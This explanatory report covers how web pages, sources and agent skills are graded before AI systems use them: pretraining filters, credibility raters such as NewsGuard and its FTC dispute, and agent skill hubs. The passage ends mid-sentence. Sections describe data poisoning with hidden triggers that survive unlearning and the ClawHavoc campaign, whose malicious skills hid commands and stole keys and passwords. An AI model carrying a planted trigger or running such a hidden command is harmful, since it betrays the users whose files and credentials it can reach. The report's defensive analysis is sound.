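# Grading Web Data Before an AI System Uses It: Credibility, Comments and Popularity

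## What is graded, and at what moment

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, most of it taken from the web. Many AI systems built on such models also search the web while answering a question. Some of these systems, called agents, can install and run add-ons from public catalogues. Nobody checks all of this material by hand, so developers and platforms grade each item with a number or label that determines whether a system uses it and how heavily. They may compute the grade from a page's wording, its publisher's record, the number of votes or downloads, the comments underneath, or the number of other pages that agree.

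Grading is one part of the wider problem of data integrity, which concerns whether an item is accurate, comes from its stated source and has not been tampered with. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025) treat protection from tampering as only the security side of integrity. They also require data to be complete, accurate when collected and from a trustworthy source, so an unaltered copy of a false page does not meet their definition.

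### Three moments of use

Web data reaches a model during pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training. Developers collect pages in bulk and usually select among them with a program that uses a quality score, a grade computed from the text of each page. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that web text may contain substantial inaccuracies, and that these lead models to invent facts and write less coherently.

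Many wrong grades at this stage probably do little harm. The survey cites work by Havrilla and Iyer in which models still reasoned robustly after training on low or moderate amounts of noise. But *Delta-Influence* (2024), a paper on removing the effects of bad data, describes how even minor deliberate changes to a large training set can be enough for a successful attack. In such an attack, called data poisoning, the attacker plants samples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, often one that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

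Repairing a model after it has trained on bad data is hard. The ideal is to delete the bad samples and retrain from scratch, but that is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper approximations called machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", reports tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which all the samples to be forgotten were poisoned. Across several kinds of attack and model, the methods often left the planted behaviour in place.

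Even full retraining may not help. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) examines the more realistic case in which the developer has found only some of the poison. The new model then learns the same trigger from the samples that were missed. In the paper's experiments, full retraining healed 40.68% of the poison, while the proposed method healed 93.72%. Retraining is therefore not always the best repair, and with either method someone must notice the problem and identify at least part of its cause.

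In retrieval, by contrast, the system fetches documents while answering a question so that the model can base its answer on them. This does not change the model. If a bad page gets too high a grade, the person who asked gets a bad answer, as does anyone who asks something similar while the page still ranks well. The operator can quickly drop the page from the search results, but the answers already given are harder to retract because people may have acted on them or passed them on.

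In *Technological Approaches to Improving Credibility Assessment on the Web* (2018), the W3C Credible Web Community Group points out that a site can change its content or secretly show different content to different visitors. (W3C develops technical standards for the web, but this report is a discussion document, not a standard.) A page's grade may therefore not apply to a later version. The group suggests tying each grade to a fixed version, using third-party archives and secure hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change when the file changes.

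At the third moment, the system installs something, such as a skill, which is a package that gives an agent a new ability. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a skill is typically a folder containing a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent reads the instructions and may run the scripts with its own privileges. The skill can reach any files, passwords and network connections the user has opened to the agent.

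People find skills on public hubs such as ClawHub, which serves an open-source assistant named OpenClaw. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found more than 56,000 skills listed there and traced how an installation happens. The user types a plain request such as "install skill vetter", and the assistant turns it into a call to the marketplace. When the assistant cannot tell which skill the user means, it runs a search and takes the top result, so the ranking alone determines what runs on the user's machine.

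Wrong grades have already caused harm here. In February 2026 security researchers disclosed ClawHavoc, a campaign that had planted malicious skills on ClawHub. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, reports that a first audit by the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. Later reporting put the total at 1,184. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the skills stole access keys, passwords stored in browsers and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers needed only an account older than a week, and they also inflated download counts and ratings.

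Uninstalling such a skill stops further theft but doesn't undo earlier theft. The victim can cancel keys and change passwords, but usually can't recover stolen cryptocurrency.

### Five properties behind one number

People who build training sets speak of "high-quality" text, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, observe that they often do so without defining it, offering Wikipedia as an example and leaving it there. The word covers at least five properties:

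- The item is well written.
- It is useful for training, in that a model trained with it does better at something its developers care about.
- It is true.
- It comes from a credible source. Source credibility is how far a publisher or site can be relied on to be accurate, judged apart from any single page.
- It is safe to act on: a person or agent who follows the instructions, or runs the code, comes to no harm.

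Qualities such as polished wording and factual reliability often go together, so a single score can look adequate, but a text can have one without the other. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter sorts text by how closely its wording resembles books, Wikipedia and popular web articles as opposed to a random sample of the web. They then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly. The ratings apply to outlets rather than individual articles, and an unreliable outlet prints true stories too, so this is strictly a finding about sources. But a filter of this kind uses only word patterns, and an unreliable outlet can publish well-edited articles.

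Usefulness for training is the property furthest from ordinary ideas of quality. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small language models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, up to 25% of the mixture. The more of these posts a model was trained on, the more toxic its raw output was, but the easier the toxicity was to remove. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress it, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on clean text alone. Their explanation is that a model needs enough examples of abuse to form a distinct internal representation of it, which a later correction can target.

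The models had only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and the researchers call 25% exaggerated and advise against it. The experiment shows that a page can be ugly and worthless to a reader but still of some use to a developer, though it doesn't show that abuse is good training data in general.

Developers test models on sets of questions, and copies of these questions leak onto the web. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that one widely used quality classifier ranks the leaked questions very high. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and the leaked questions are all among them, their share of the training data rises about twentyfold. The questions are clear and correct, but once a model has trained on them, its test score is a poor measure of its ability.

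Truth and source credibility differ most clearly for a whistle-blower, who may be right but have no standing. The W3C group raises this case when it warns against letting platforms carry only certified publishers. Conversely, a respected fact-checking site quotes many false claims to refute them, and a crude grader might mark the site down for containing them.

Good writing and accuracy are weaker evidence of safety than of the other properties graded. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheet files. Its instructions are tidy and its purpose is ordinary, but one line, presented as a validation step, is a malicious command. A reader grading the text for clarity would pass it. An item can also be dangerous without being deceptive, such as a manual page that accurately explains a command that erases a disk.

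### Ways of judging an item

There are only so many ways to find out whether something on the web deserves belief. The W3C group sorts them into four strategies.

*Inspection* means examining an item for features that tend to go with high or low credibility. It requires only the page, so a program can do it for an entire crawl.

*Corroboration* means picking out the important claims and checking them against other sources, such as published fact-checks. The group considers thorough corroboration too slow for people to do routinely, and it fails when the other sources are suspect too.

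Grading by *reputation* assesses a page's provider, rather than the page itself, by what others say about that provider. The method can start with a few trusted "root" providers, whose statements help to assess other providers, whose statements then help to assess more. It works poorly for new providers. *SkillSieve* (2026), a study of malicious-skill detection, counted roughly 16,800 publisher names in its copy of ClawHub, and a hub that accepts week-old accounts will always have many publishers with no record to consult.

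*Transparency* relies on what providers disclose about themselves, such as who owns and funds them or whether an article is opinion or satire. These disclosures are easy to fake. The group thinks they become useful when someone can corroborate them, or when false ones bring legal or social penalties.

The group was writing mainly about people reading news, and it defines credible information as information that *appears* unlikely to mislead a given audience. A counterfeit that fools everyone is credible by that definition. The definition is reasonable, since nobody can directly check the truth of every claim, but it means that a high credibility score measures an impression, which can be manufactured.

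### Proxies and Campbell's law

All four strategies depend on proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for what one wants to know. Sometimes one proxy stands in for another. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for training data. A large language model scores sample pages for "educational" value, and a much smaller model learns to imitate those scores, because running the large model over the whole collection would take too much compute. The small model's score is thus a proxy for the large model's, which is itself a proxy for the page's usefulness. Rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia raises its score even though the information is meant to stay the same.

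A proxy like this can still be useful. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that such filters reliably improve models' test results. The improvement comes largely from discarding the worst material, not from the surviving pages' resemblance to the high-quality examples the filter learned from. Since designers were wrong about why these filters work, they may also misjudge where the filters will stop working.

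The problem is more serious when people have a reason to influence the proxy. In the 1970s the American social scientist Donald Campbell stated that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. In one of his examples, Soviet factories judged by the weight of their output made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, while factories judged by the number of items made their smallest.

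Another of his examples bears more directly on web data. He observed that people in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the voting figures, although officials guarded the vote far more elaborately. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, and people had always tried to corrupt them. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. By the same reasoning, a signal that predicted good pages well while nobody relied on it may predict them badly once it is used to choose what AI systems read.

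The W3C group predicted that if automated credibility scoring spread, attackers would engineer misleading pages to score well, much as spammers do with search engines. One defence it suggested was to give extra weight to features that honest publishers can supply more easily than attackers, such as correct grammar and journalistic language. That advice is much less useful now, because anyone can produce both with a language model and almost no effort. The group also foresaw a contest between competing AI systems, and doubted that inspection alone would keep working in the long run.

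### Counting the errors

Every grader makes mistakes, and four terms describe them. A *false positive* is an item that the grader marks as having the target property when it does not. A *false negative* is an item that has the property but that the grader misses. *Precision* is the share of marked items that have the property. *Recall* is the share of items with the property that the grader marks.

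The meaning of "false positive" depends on what the grader is meant to detect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz use the term as it applies to a filter for good pages, where it means a bad page let in, whereas for a scanner that detects malicious skills it means a harmless skill blocked.

Suppose the 341 malicious skills found in the ClawHub audit were the only ones among the 2,857, and that a scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 307 malicious skills and about 126 harmless ones, so its recall would be 90% and its precision about 71%. If only 1% of the skills had been malicious, the same scanner, with the same error rates, would flag about 26 malicious skills and 141 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to roughly 16%. Any report of a detector's precision should therefore include the share of bad items in the test.

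In the first case the scanner also misses 34 malicious skills. A pre-training set might absorb a similar share of ordinary bad pages without much harm, if nobody planted them on purpose. But an agent that installs one of those 34 skills may hand over its user's passwords the same day. It therefore makes sense to treat safety at installation as a gate, a condition an item must meet before its other scores count, and to set it for high recall even if it blocks many harmless skills.

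## Grading the text of a page for training

A grader for pre-training data must use little compute per page because it has to process an enormous number of pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents. Developers therefore use crude, fast filters to discard most of the pool before scoring the rest with graders that need more compute.

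### Extraction, rules and duplicates

Most public pipelines begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. The first step, extraction, pulls the text out of a page's raw code, ideally without the menus and notices around it. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that these still contained too much menu text. They were building FineWeb, a free collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To settle most design choices, they trained small models that were identical except for their data and compared them on standard tests, known as benchmarks. Models trained on text from a stricter extractor did clearly better.

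Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found the same thing while building a rival collection, DCLM. Better extraction raised their score by at least 2.5 points on Core, an average over 22 benchmarks where 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

The next filters use only a page's address and its language. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that blocks web addresses on a blocklist before extracting text, then removes pages whose language a classifier can't clearly identify. Only 48% of the documents remain.

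Rule-based filters keep or discard extracted text based on a count of something in it. The rules behind C4, an older collection, drop lines that don't end in a punctuation mark. They also drop pages that contain a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the dummy text "lorem ipsum". When Penedo and colleagues tested these rules one by one, the punctuation rule helped most on the benchmark they tracked, but it also removed about 30% of all tokens.

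To find rules that would waste less text, they computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse sample of pages and looked for values that were common only in the worse one. This gave 16 candidate rules, of which they kept three. A page fails if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines make up at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. None of them depends on what the page means, so a poem or a menu can fail the third because its lines are short.

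When the target language is less common, very little of a web crawl remains after filtering. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a mainly German model, describes how one crawl of 2.3 billion documents was filtered. The language filter left 19.2 million, and rules for lines and whole documents cut that to 3.7 million. Filters for addresses and profanity each removed only about 1% of their input. Removing duplicates then halved the total to 1.87 million, or 0.08% of the original.

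A duplicate remover keeps one copy from each group of near-identical pages in the whole collection. Comparing every page with every other would take too long, so FineWeb uses a shortcut called MinHash. A program splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. The probability that two pages match on any one number equals their similarity, J, which is the number of runs that both pages contain divided by the number that either contains. The program divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if they match on all eight numbers in at least one group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when J is 0.75 and about 5% when J is 0.5.

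Removing more duplicates can leave worse text. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest, and lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained one model on what remained of a 2013 snapshot and another on what had been removed from it, and the model trained on the removed text was better. The remaining text had more adverts, keyword lists and broken formatting, presumably because it consisted of pages with no near-copy in any later crawl. The team decided to remove duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can enter FineWeb many times. This unintentionally gives long-lived pages extra weight.

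### Resemblance to trusted text

The remaining filters score each page. A perplexity filter runs the page through a language model trained on reference text, often Wikipedia. Perplexity is low when the model predicts each next word well, and the developer keeps the pages with low values. Because the score depends on how predictable the wording is, a false sentence in an encyclopaedic style can score as well as a true one.

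A trained classifier learns from examples of both reference text and ordinary web text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is the best-known early case. Its reference text included popular web articles from WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The filter gives each page a score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means the closest resemblance to the reference text.

OpenAI did not use a fixed pass mark. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s. A parameter called alpha, which OpenAI set to 9, controls how rare the large numbers are. In the version of the distribution that starts at zero, the chance of drawing a number above x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − s in place of x gives the chance of keeping a page:

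P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

The chance of being kept is therefore 1.1⁻⁹, or about 42%, for a page scoring 0.9 and 1.9⁻⁹, or about 0.3%, for a page scoring 0.1. A page with a perfect score is always kept. The rule strongly favours high scores but still admits some text unlike the reference set. If a crawl held about 137 pages scoring 0.1 for every page scoring 0.9, both groups would contribute about the same number of pages to the training data.

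*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that filtering cut the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The developers then graded whole collections by setting how often each was used in training. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered crawl, so a Wikipedia article had nearly eight times the weight of a web page that had passed the filter.

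How strictly to filter depended partly on how much text was needed. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection, copied the rule with its own classifier. Setting alpha to 9 would have kept 6% of its crawl, so it used 3, which kept 24% and supplied the amount of text needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) then trained models on equal amounts of text filtered at six values of alpha. According to Gururangan and colleagues, it found that aggressive filtering made the models worse at later tasks. A score that identifies the worst pages well may therefore still be a poor guide to the best ones.

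### FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

Large language models made it possible to grade pages against written criteria. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, grade 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The grade is a sum of points. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the grading instructions for other languages and gives their wording. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertising surrounds it. A superficial or badly organised page can still earn a second. The third requires key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth is for pages "perfectly suited" to teaching at primary or grade school. These criteria cover topic, level and presentation, so a clear lesson with wrong facts could meet them.

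Penedo and colleagues emphasised school so that the grader would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

They used 410,000 of Llama's grades to train a much smaller grader, which turns a page into a list of numbers representing its content and computes a score from them by linear regression. On the other 50,000 pages, it separated grades of 3 and above from the rest with an F1 score of 82%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.) This score measures how well the small model imitates Llama, which is harder to do for exact grades. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on an Arabic model, quotes an average F1 of only 50% across the individual grades for the same grader.

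Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to the 1.3 trillion of FineWeb-Edu. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Penedo and colleagues then trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, using 350 billion tokens for each. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% compared with 46%. These differences came from the choice of pages alone. Both models were still weak on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%.

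For DCLM, Li and colleagues used a grader that needs less computation: fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and short word sequences. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers made largely with language models, and from well-rated posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were random crawled pages that had already passed rule-based filters. DCLM keeps the top-scoring 10%.

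Before settling on this design, they compared several filters by training models of 1.4 billion parameters on the output of each:

| Filter | Basis of the grade | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Counts such as line length and repetition | 27.5 |
| PageRank, top 20% | Links between pages | 26.1 |
| Semantic duplicate removal | Overlap in content with other pages | 27.1 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | Resemblance to positive examples | 27.2 |
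| AskLLM | A language model's verdict on whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts the text | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Whether the right words are among a model's likely choices | 29.2 |
| fastText | Resemblance to positive examples | 30.2 |

Some of these gaps are small, and Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently study how much results vary between training runs. The order in the middle of the table therefore means little. Still, one of the simplest programs came first, ahead of a language model prompted to assess each page.

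The choice of positive examples made a bigger difference. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 on Core when the fastText filter's positive examples were the instructions and Reddit explanations, 37.5 when they were an approximation of GPT-3's reference set, and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia alone. With the same number of parameters and 280 billion training tokens, a model trained on DCLM scored 50.8% on MMLU, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%.

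Leaked test questions could explain such gains, since at least one widely used classifier ranks them very high. Li and colleagues checked by deleting passages that matched questions from two of their benchmarks and retraining the model. The scores did not fall, and the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. The check covers only two tests and could miss reworded questions, but it makes leakage an unlikely explanation for most of the gain.

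### Graders in 2025 and 2026

Later pipelines combine the two designs. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a model for phones and other small devices, uses fastText because it needs much less computation than a grader based on a language model. But the classifier's positive examples include pages that a large model graded above 4, as well as instruction data, real teaching materials and synthetic textbook passages. The developers refine the classifier in rounds. Their hypothesis is that text that improves a model in training will also make good examples for the classifier.

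Projects in other languages have reused FineWeb-Edu's instructions. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* trained an Arabic grader on 100,000 pages, and its average F1 of 0.48 was close to that of the English original. It treats a score of 2 as high quality, while FineWeb-Edu requires 3, so the same page can pass in one collection and fail in the other under almost the same criteria.

Some developers give each page several grades instead of one. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a German project, a large model graded 500,000 pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, and the researchers trained a small grader for each quality.

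*DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of criteria to 14 and used a language model to help choose them. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain what made documents with the highest and lowest 2% of perplexity unusual. They derived 13 criteria from its answers, including accuracy, coherence, originality and professionalism, and added an overall score. GPT-4 then graded 35,700 documents for $13,858, and the researchers trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to do the same. The smaller model matched GPT-4's overall score in 81.3% of test cases.

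To test whether the grades were useful, they trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected from a collection of 447 billion. Selecting by the 13 criteria beat the best earlier method by 0.4% to 4.3% on ten tasks. A model trained only on pages with the top overall score beat one trained on 50% more text picked without regard to quality.

The check against human opinion is much weaker. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of five people more than 95% of the time, but on only 20 documents, which the researchers picked so that ten were clearly good and ten clearly poor. The test left out the pages in between, where a filter is most useful. Peng and colleagues call this validation subjective and hope for a more rigorous method.

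### What the score measures

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, which first circulated in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, explains mathematically why classifier filters work more by removing bad pages than by finding pages like the reference set. Suppose that a classifier learns from equal numbers of reference and web pages. If it works perfectly, its score for a page is

s = p_H / (p_H + p_L)

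where p_H is how common such pages are in the reference set and p_L is how common they are in the crawl. The ranking depends on the ratio between the two. If recipes made up 10% of both, a recipe would score 0.5. If grammar exercises made up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the crawl, an exercise would score 0.99, although the reference set contained ten times as many recipes. A page does well by being unlike the mass of the web, which is how these filters remove noise.

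The paper's experiments support this. They involved training small models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a crawl, using several reference sets. Benchmark results generally improved as the filtering got stricter. If the filter had been finding text like the reference set, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting that set. With most reference sets, they improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filtering led to worse predictions than no filtering.

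In another test, the researchers built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on web pages selected using it reached 53.8%. Similarly, Li and colleagues had found that adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources to DCLM lowered the Core score from 31.1 to 29.9, although adding the same sources improved three weaker collections.

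*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* also proposes a stricter test of quality. If one body of text is truly cleaner than another, training on the clean text should give better predictions even on the dirty text. This mostly held when the researchers scrambled the word order in some documents to make the dirty text, but not when they ranked pages by classifier score. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style and subject than of quality.

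Gururangan and colleagues had already examined whose style and which subjects the GPT-3 filter favors. They ran their copy of the filter over 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which they could match to census data by location. Papers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest: with the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values raised the average score by one percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools, but because they tend to occur together, the score gap between a rich city and a poor rural district is much larger than any single effect.

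Subject matter had a stronger influence. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles written in the first or second person scored 5 points lower. The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam and found only a weak correlation with the examiners' marks (0.12). The essay question predicted the score far better than the marks did. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than answers about whether to travel in a group. Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

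These preferences also help explain why the filter did not separate reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, because both publish formal prose about public affairs. *Dolma* (2024), another open collection, accepts the broader criticism and describes the criteria in such filters, including its own, as "inherently ideological".

Rubrics have not removed graders' preference for style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how much a Wikipedia-style rewrite raises a page's score, using 100,000 FineWeb pages and three educational graders. The average score rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and between 5% and 7% of the pages moved from a failing score to a passing one, depending on the grader. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a well-organised page can be easier to learn from and automatic rewriting never preserves the content exactly.

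The large model's grades may be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people grade each of 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, and these grades averaged 0.77 points below the model's. The sample came from pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

### Harmful and false pages that pass

Rule-based filters reduce the share of harmful pages by less than half. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a prompted language model to label 3 million pages sampled from three collections. The model marked 4.1% of Common Crawl pages, 3.9% of FineWeb pages and 2.11% of C4 pages as toxic. FineWeb's pipeline discards a lot of text, but it evidently discards harmless and toxic pages at nearly the same rate.

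C4's figure is probably lower because C4 excludes any page containing a word from a banned list. But Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that such lists disproportionately exclude text by and about minority groups.

Perplexity filters have a similar weakness. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that hate speech and sexually explicit material persist after perplexity filtering. It cites earlier work by Luccioni and Viviano, who found hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%. It also objects that such studies rely on small samples, which may miss how harmful content varies between languages.

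Educational graders probably do better at removing hateful text, if only as a side effect. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb predicted text from 4chan and Gab, a social network known for extremist posts, better than models trained on FineWeb-Edu did. This suggests that the educational filter had removed much of the text that resembles those sites. It removed such posts because they don't look like lessons, so hateful material written as a history lesson might still get through.

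False pages are harder to catch and count than abusive ones. Abuse usually shows in the wording, but a labeler has to know the truth to spot a false date or an invented side effect of a drug. DataMan's accuracy rating is meant to address this, but the grader has only the page and what it learned in training. It may detect that a page contradicts common knowledge, but it cannot check a recent event or an obscure claim, which would require corroboration from other sources.

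### The defence from benchmarks

Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they built and tested these filters to produce models that score better on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues chose a pass mark of 3 because it best balanced results on knowledge tests and other kinds of benchmark. Li and colleagues selected their classifier by its effect on test results, and found that human judgments of quality had only limited value in identifying good training data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* likewise concludes that classifier filtering "should only be seen as a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

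By that standard, accepting an article from an unreliable newspaper need not be a mistake, because a model can still learn grammar, place names and much else from it. Filtering for truth might not produce a better model, since a strict filter would throw out novels, jokes and most arguments.

This defence depends on the quality of the benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their data only on academic tests, using models without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They add that tests closer to everyday use might be more reliable. A false claim about a rare medicine or a local official will almost never change an academic test score, so developers who use these scores to tune a filter won't see that it let the claim through.

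The defence doesn't extend to other uses of the score. A FineWeb-Edu score of 4 is evidence that a page belongs in a certain kind of training set. It isn't a reason to quote the page to a user, because the benchmarks never tested whether pages with that score are accurate.

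## Grading the source: ratings, links and track records

A program that can't check a page's claims can still look up the publisher's record. One grade then covers every page on a site, so the program needs little computing power, and an unreliable publisher can't raise its grade simply by writing well. Working out the grade is the difficult part. Experts can read the site and rate it, or a program can estimate the site's standing from the links between sites or from the facts the site has got right.

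### Expert ratings

NewsGuard, an American company that Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz started in 2018, employs journalists to rate news sites. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site earns points on nine criteria, for a total score from 0 to 100. A written "Nutrition Label" gives the reasons for the score.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 22 |
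| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion properly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Four transparency criteria, such as disclosing who owns the site | 25 in total |

Sites earn most of these points for habits that make errors rarer or easier to notice. Only the first criterion depends directly on whether the site publishes falsehoods, and a site that lost all 22 points for it but met every other criterion would still score 78.

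NewsGuard used to show a green mark for scores of 60 or more and a red one for lower scores, so a site like this would have been green. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the exact score instead, because it is more precise. But a developer who uses the score to decide which sites to exclude must still choose a cut-off. It would be safer to exclude every site that fails the first criterion and use the total score only for the rest.

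Media Bias/Fact Check, another rater that researchers often use, labels an outlet's political leaning and factual accuracy. Cosentino, De Maio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Source Credibility Assessment in the Realm of Information Disorder* that both raters consider how much false news a site has published and how serious it was.

Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they agreed closely. This makes it less likely that one company's scores reflect only its own opinion, but raters could also agree because they share a blind spot.

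### The charge of political bias

A low score can cost an outlet money. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports that much of NewsGuard's business comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies looking for information they can trust. NewsGuard gives the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, a score of 20. Newsmax's spokesman calls Brill a Democratic activist and donor who started the company "to target conservative media" and cut off their advertising.

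Other critics also allege bias in NewsGuard's ratings. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), an analysis for the conservative site NewsBusters, reports that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, extends the complaint to AI, noting that NewsGuard began offering AI companies its ratings in a machine-readable format in February 2023. His headline says NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda above many American news sources.

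NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have attacked it over low ratings. Some scores support this. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* quotes several from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial. Right-leaning Fox News had 69.5, while left-leaning MS NOW had 49.5. The conservative *National Review* had 92.5 and CNN had 80. Xinhua, China's state news agency, had only 7.5, so NewsGuard does not favour all Chinese state media. The editorial still held that most rating firms lean left. Truthdig points out that the *Journal* has its own connection to NewsGuard, since Crovitz used to be the newspaper's publisher.

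These figures don't settle whether the ratings are biased. A 25-point gap would show bias only if the two groups of outlets were equally accurate, and its size depends on which outlets the critic chose. A few counterexamples can't show that the ratings are fair on average, either. A better test would be to have fact-checkers judge articles from many outlets without knowing the source, and then compare their verdicts with the ratings.

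In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its methods and journalistic materials. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already accused the company of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages but objected to the demand's scope, and in February 2026 it sued. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, filed the suit and argues in the complaint, *NewsGuard v. FTC* (2026), that the demand was "designed to burden and bleed NewsGuard".

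In March 2026 the FTC refused to withdraw the demand. It assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protects some of NewsGuard's work, but held that the company had failed to prove retaliation. That requires showing that an action was harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again and that it was taken because of the protected speech.

The following month the FTC dropped the demand anyway, saying that a settlement with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis had made it unnecessary. Under the settlement, the groups may not direct a client's money based on an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly requests it. Omnicom, another advertising group, had accepted similar terms as a condition of a merger. NewsGuard argues that the settlement left it worse off because the terms prevent it from selling ratings to the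 agencies.

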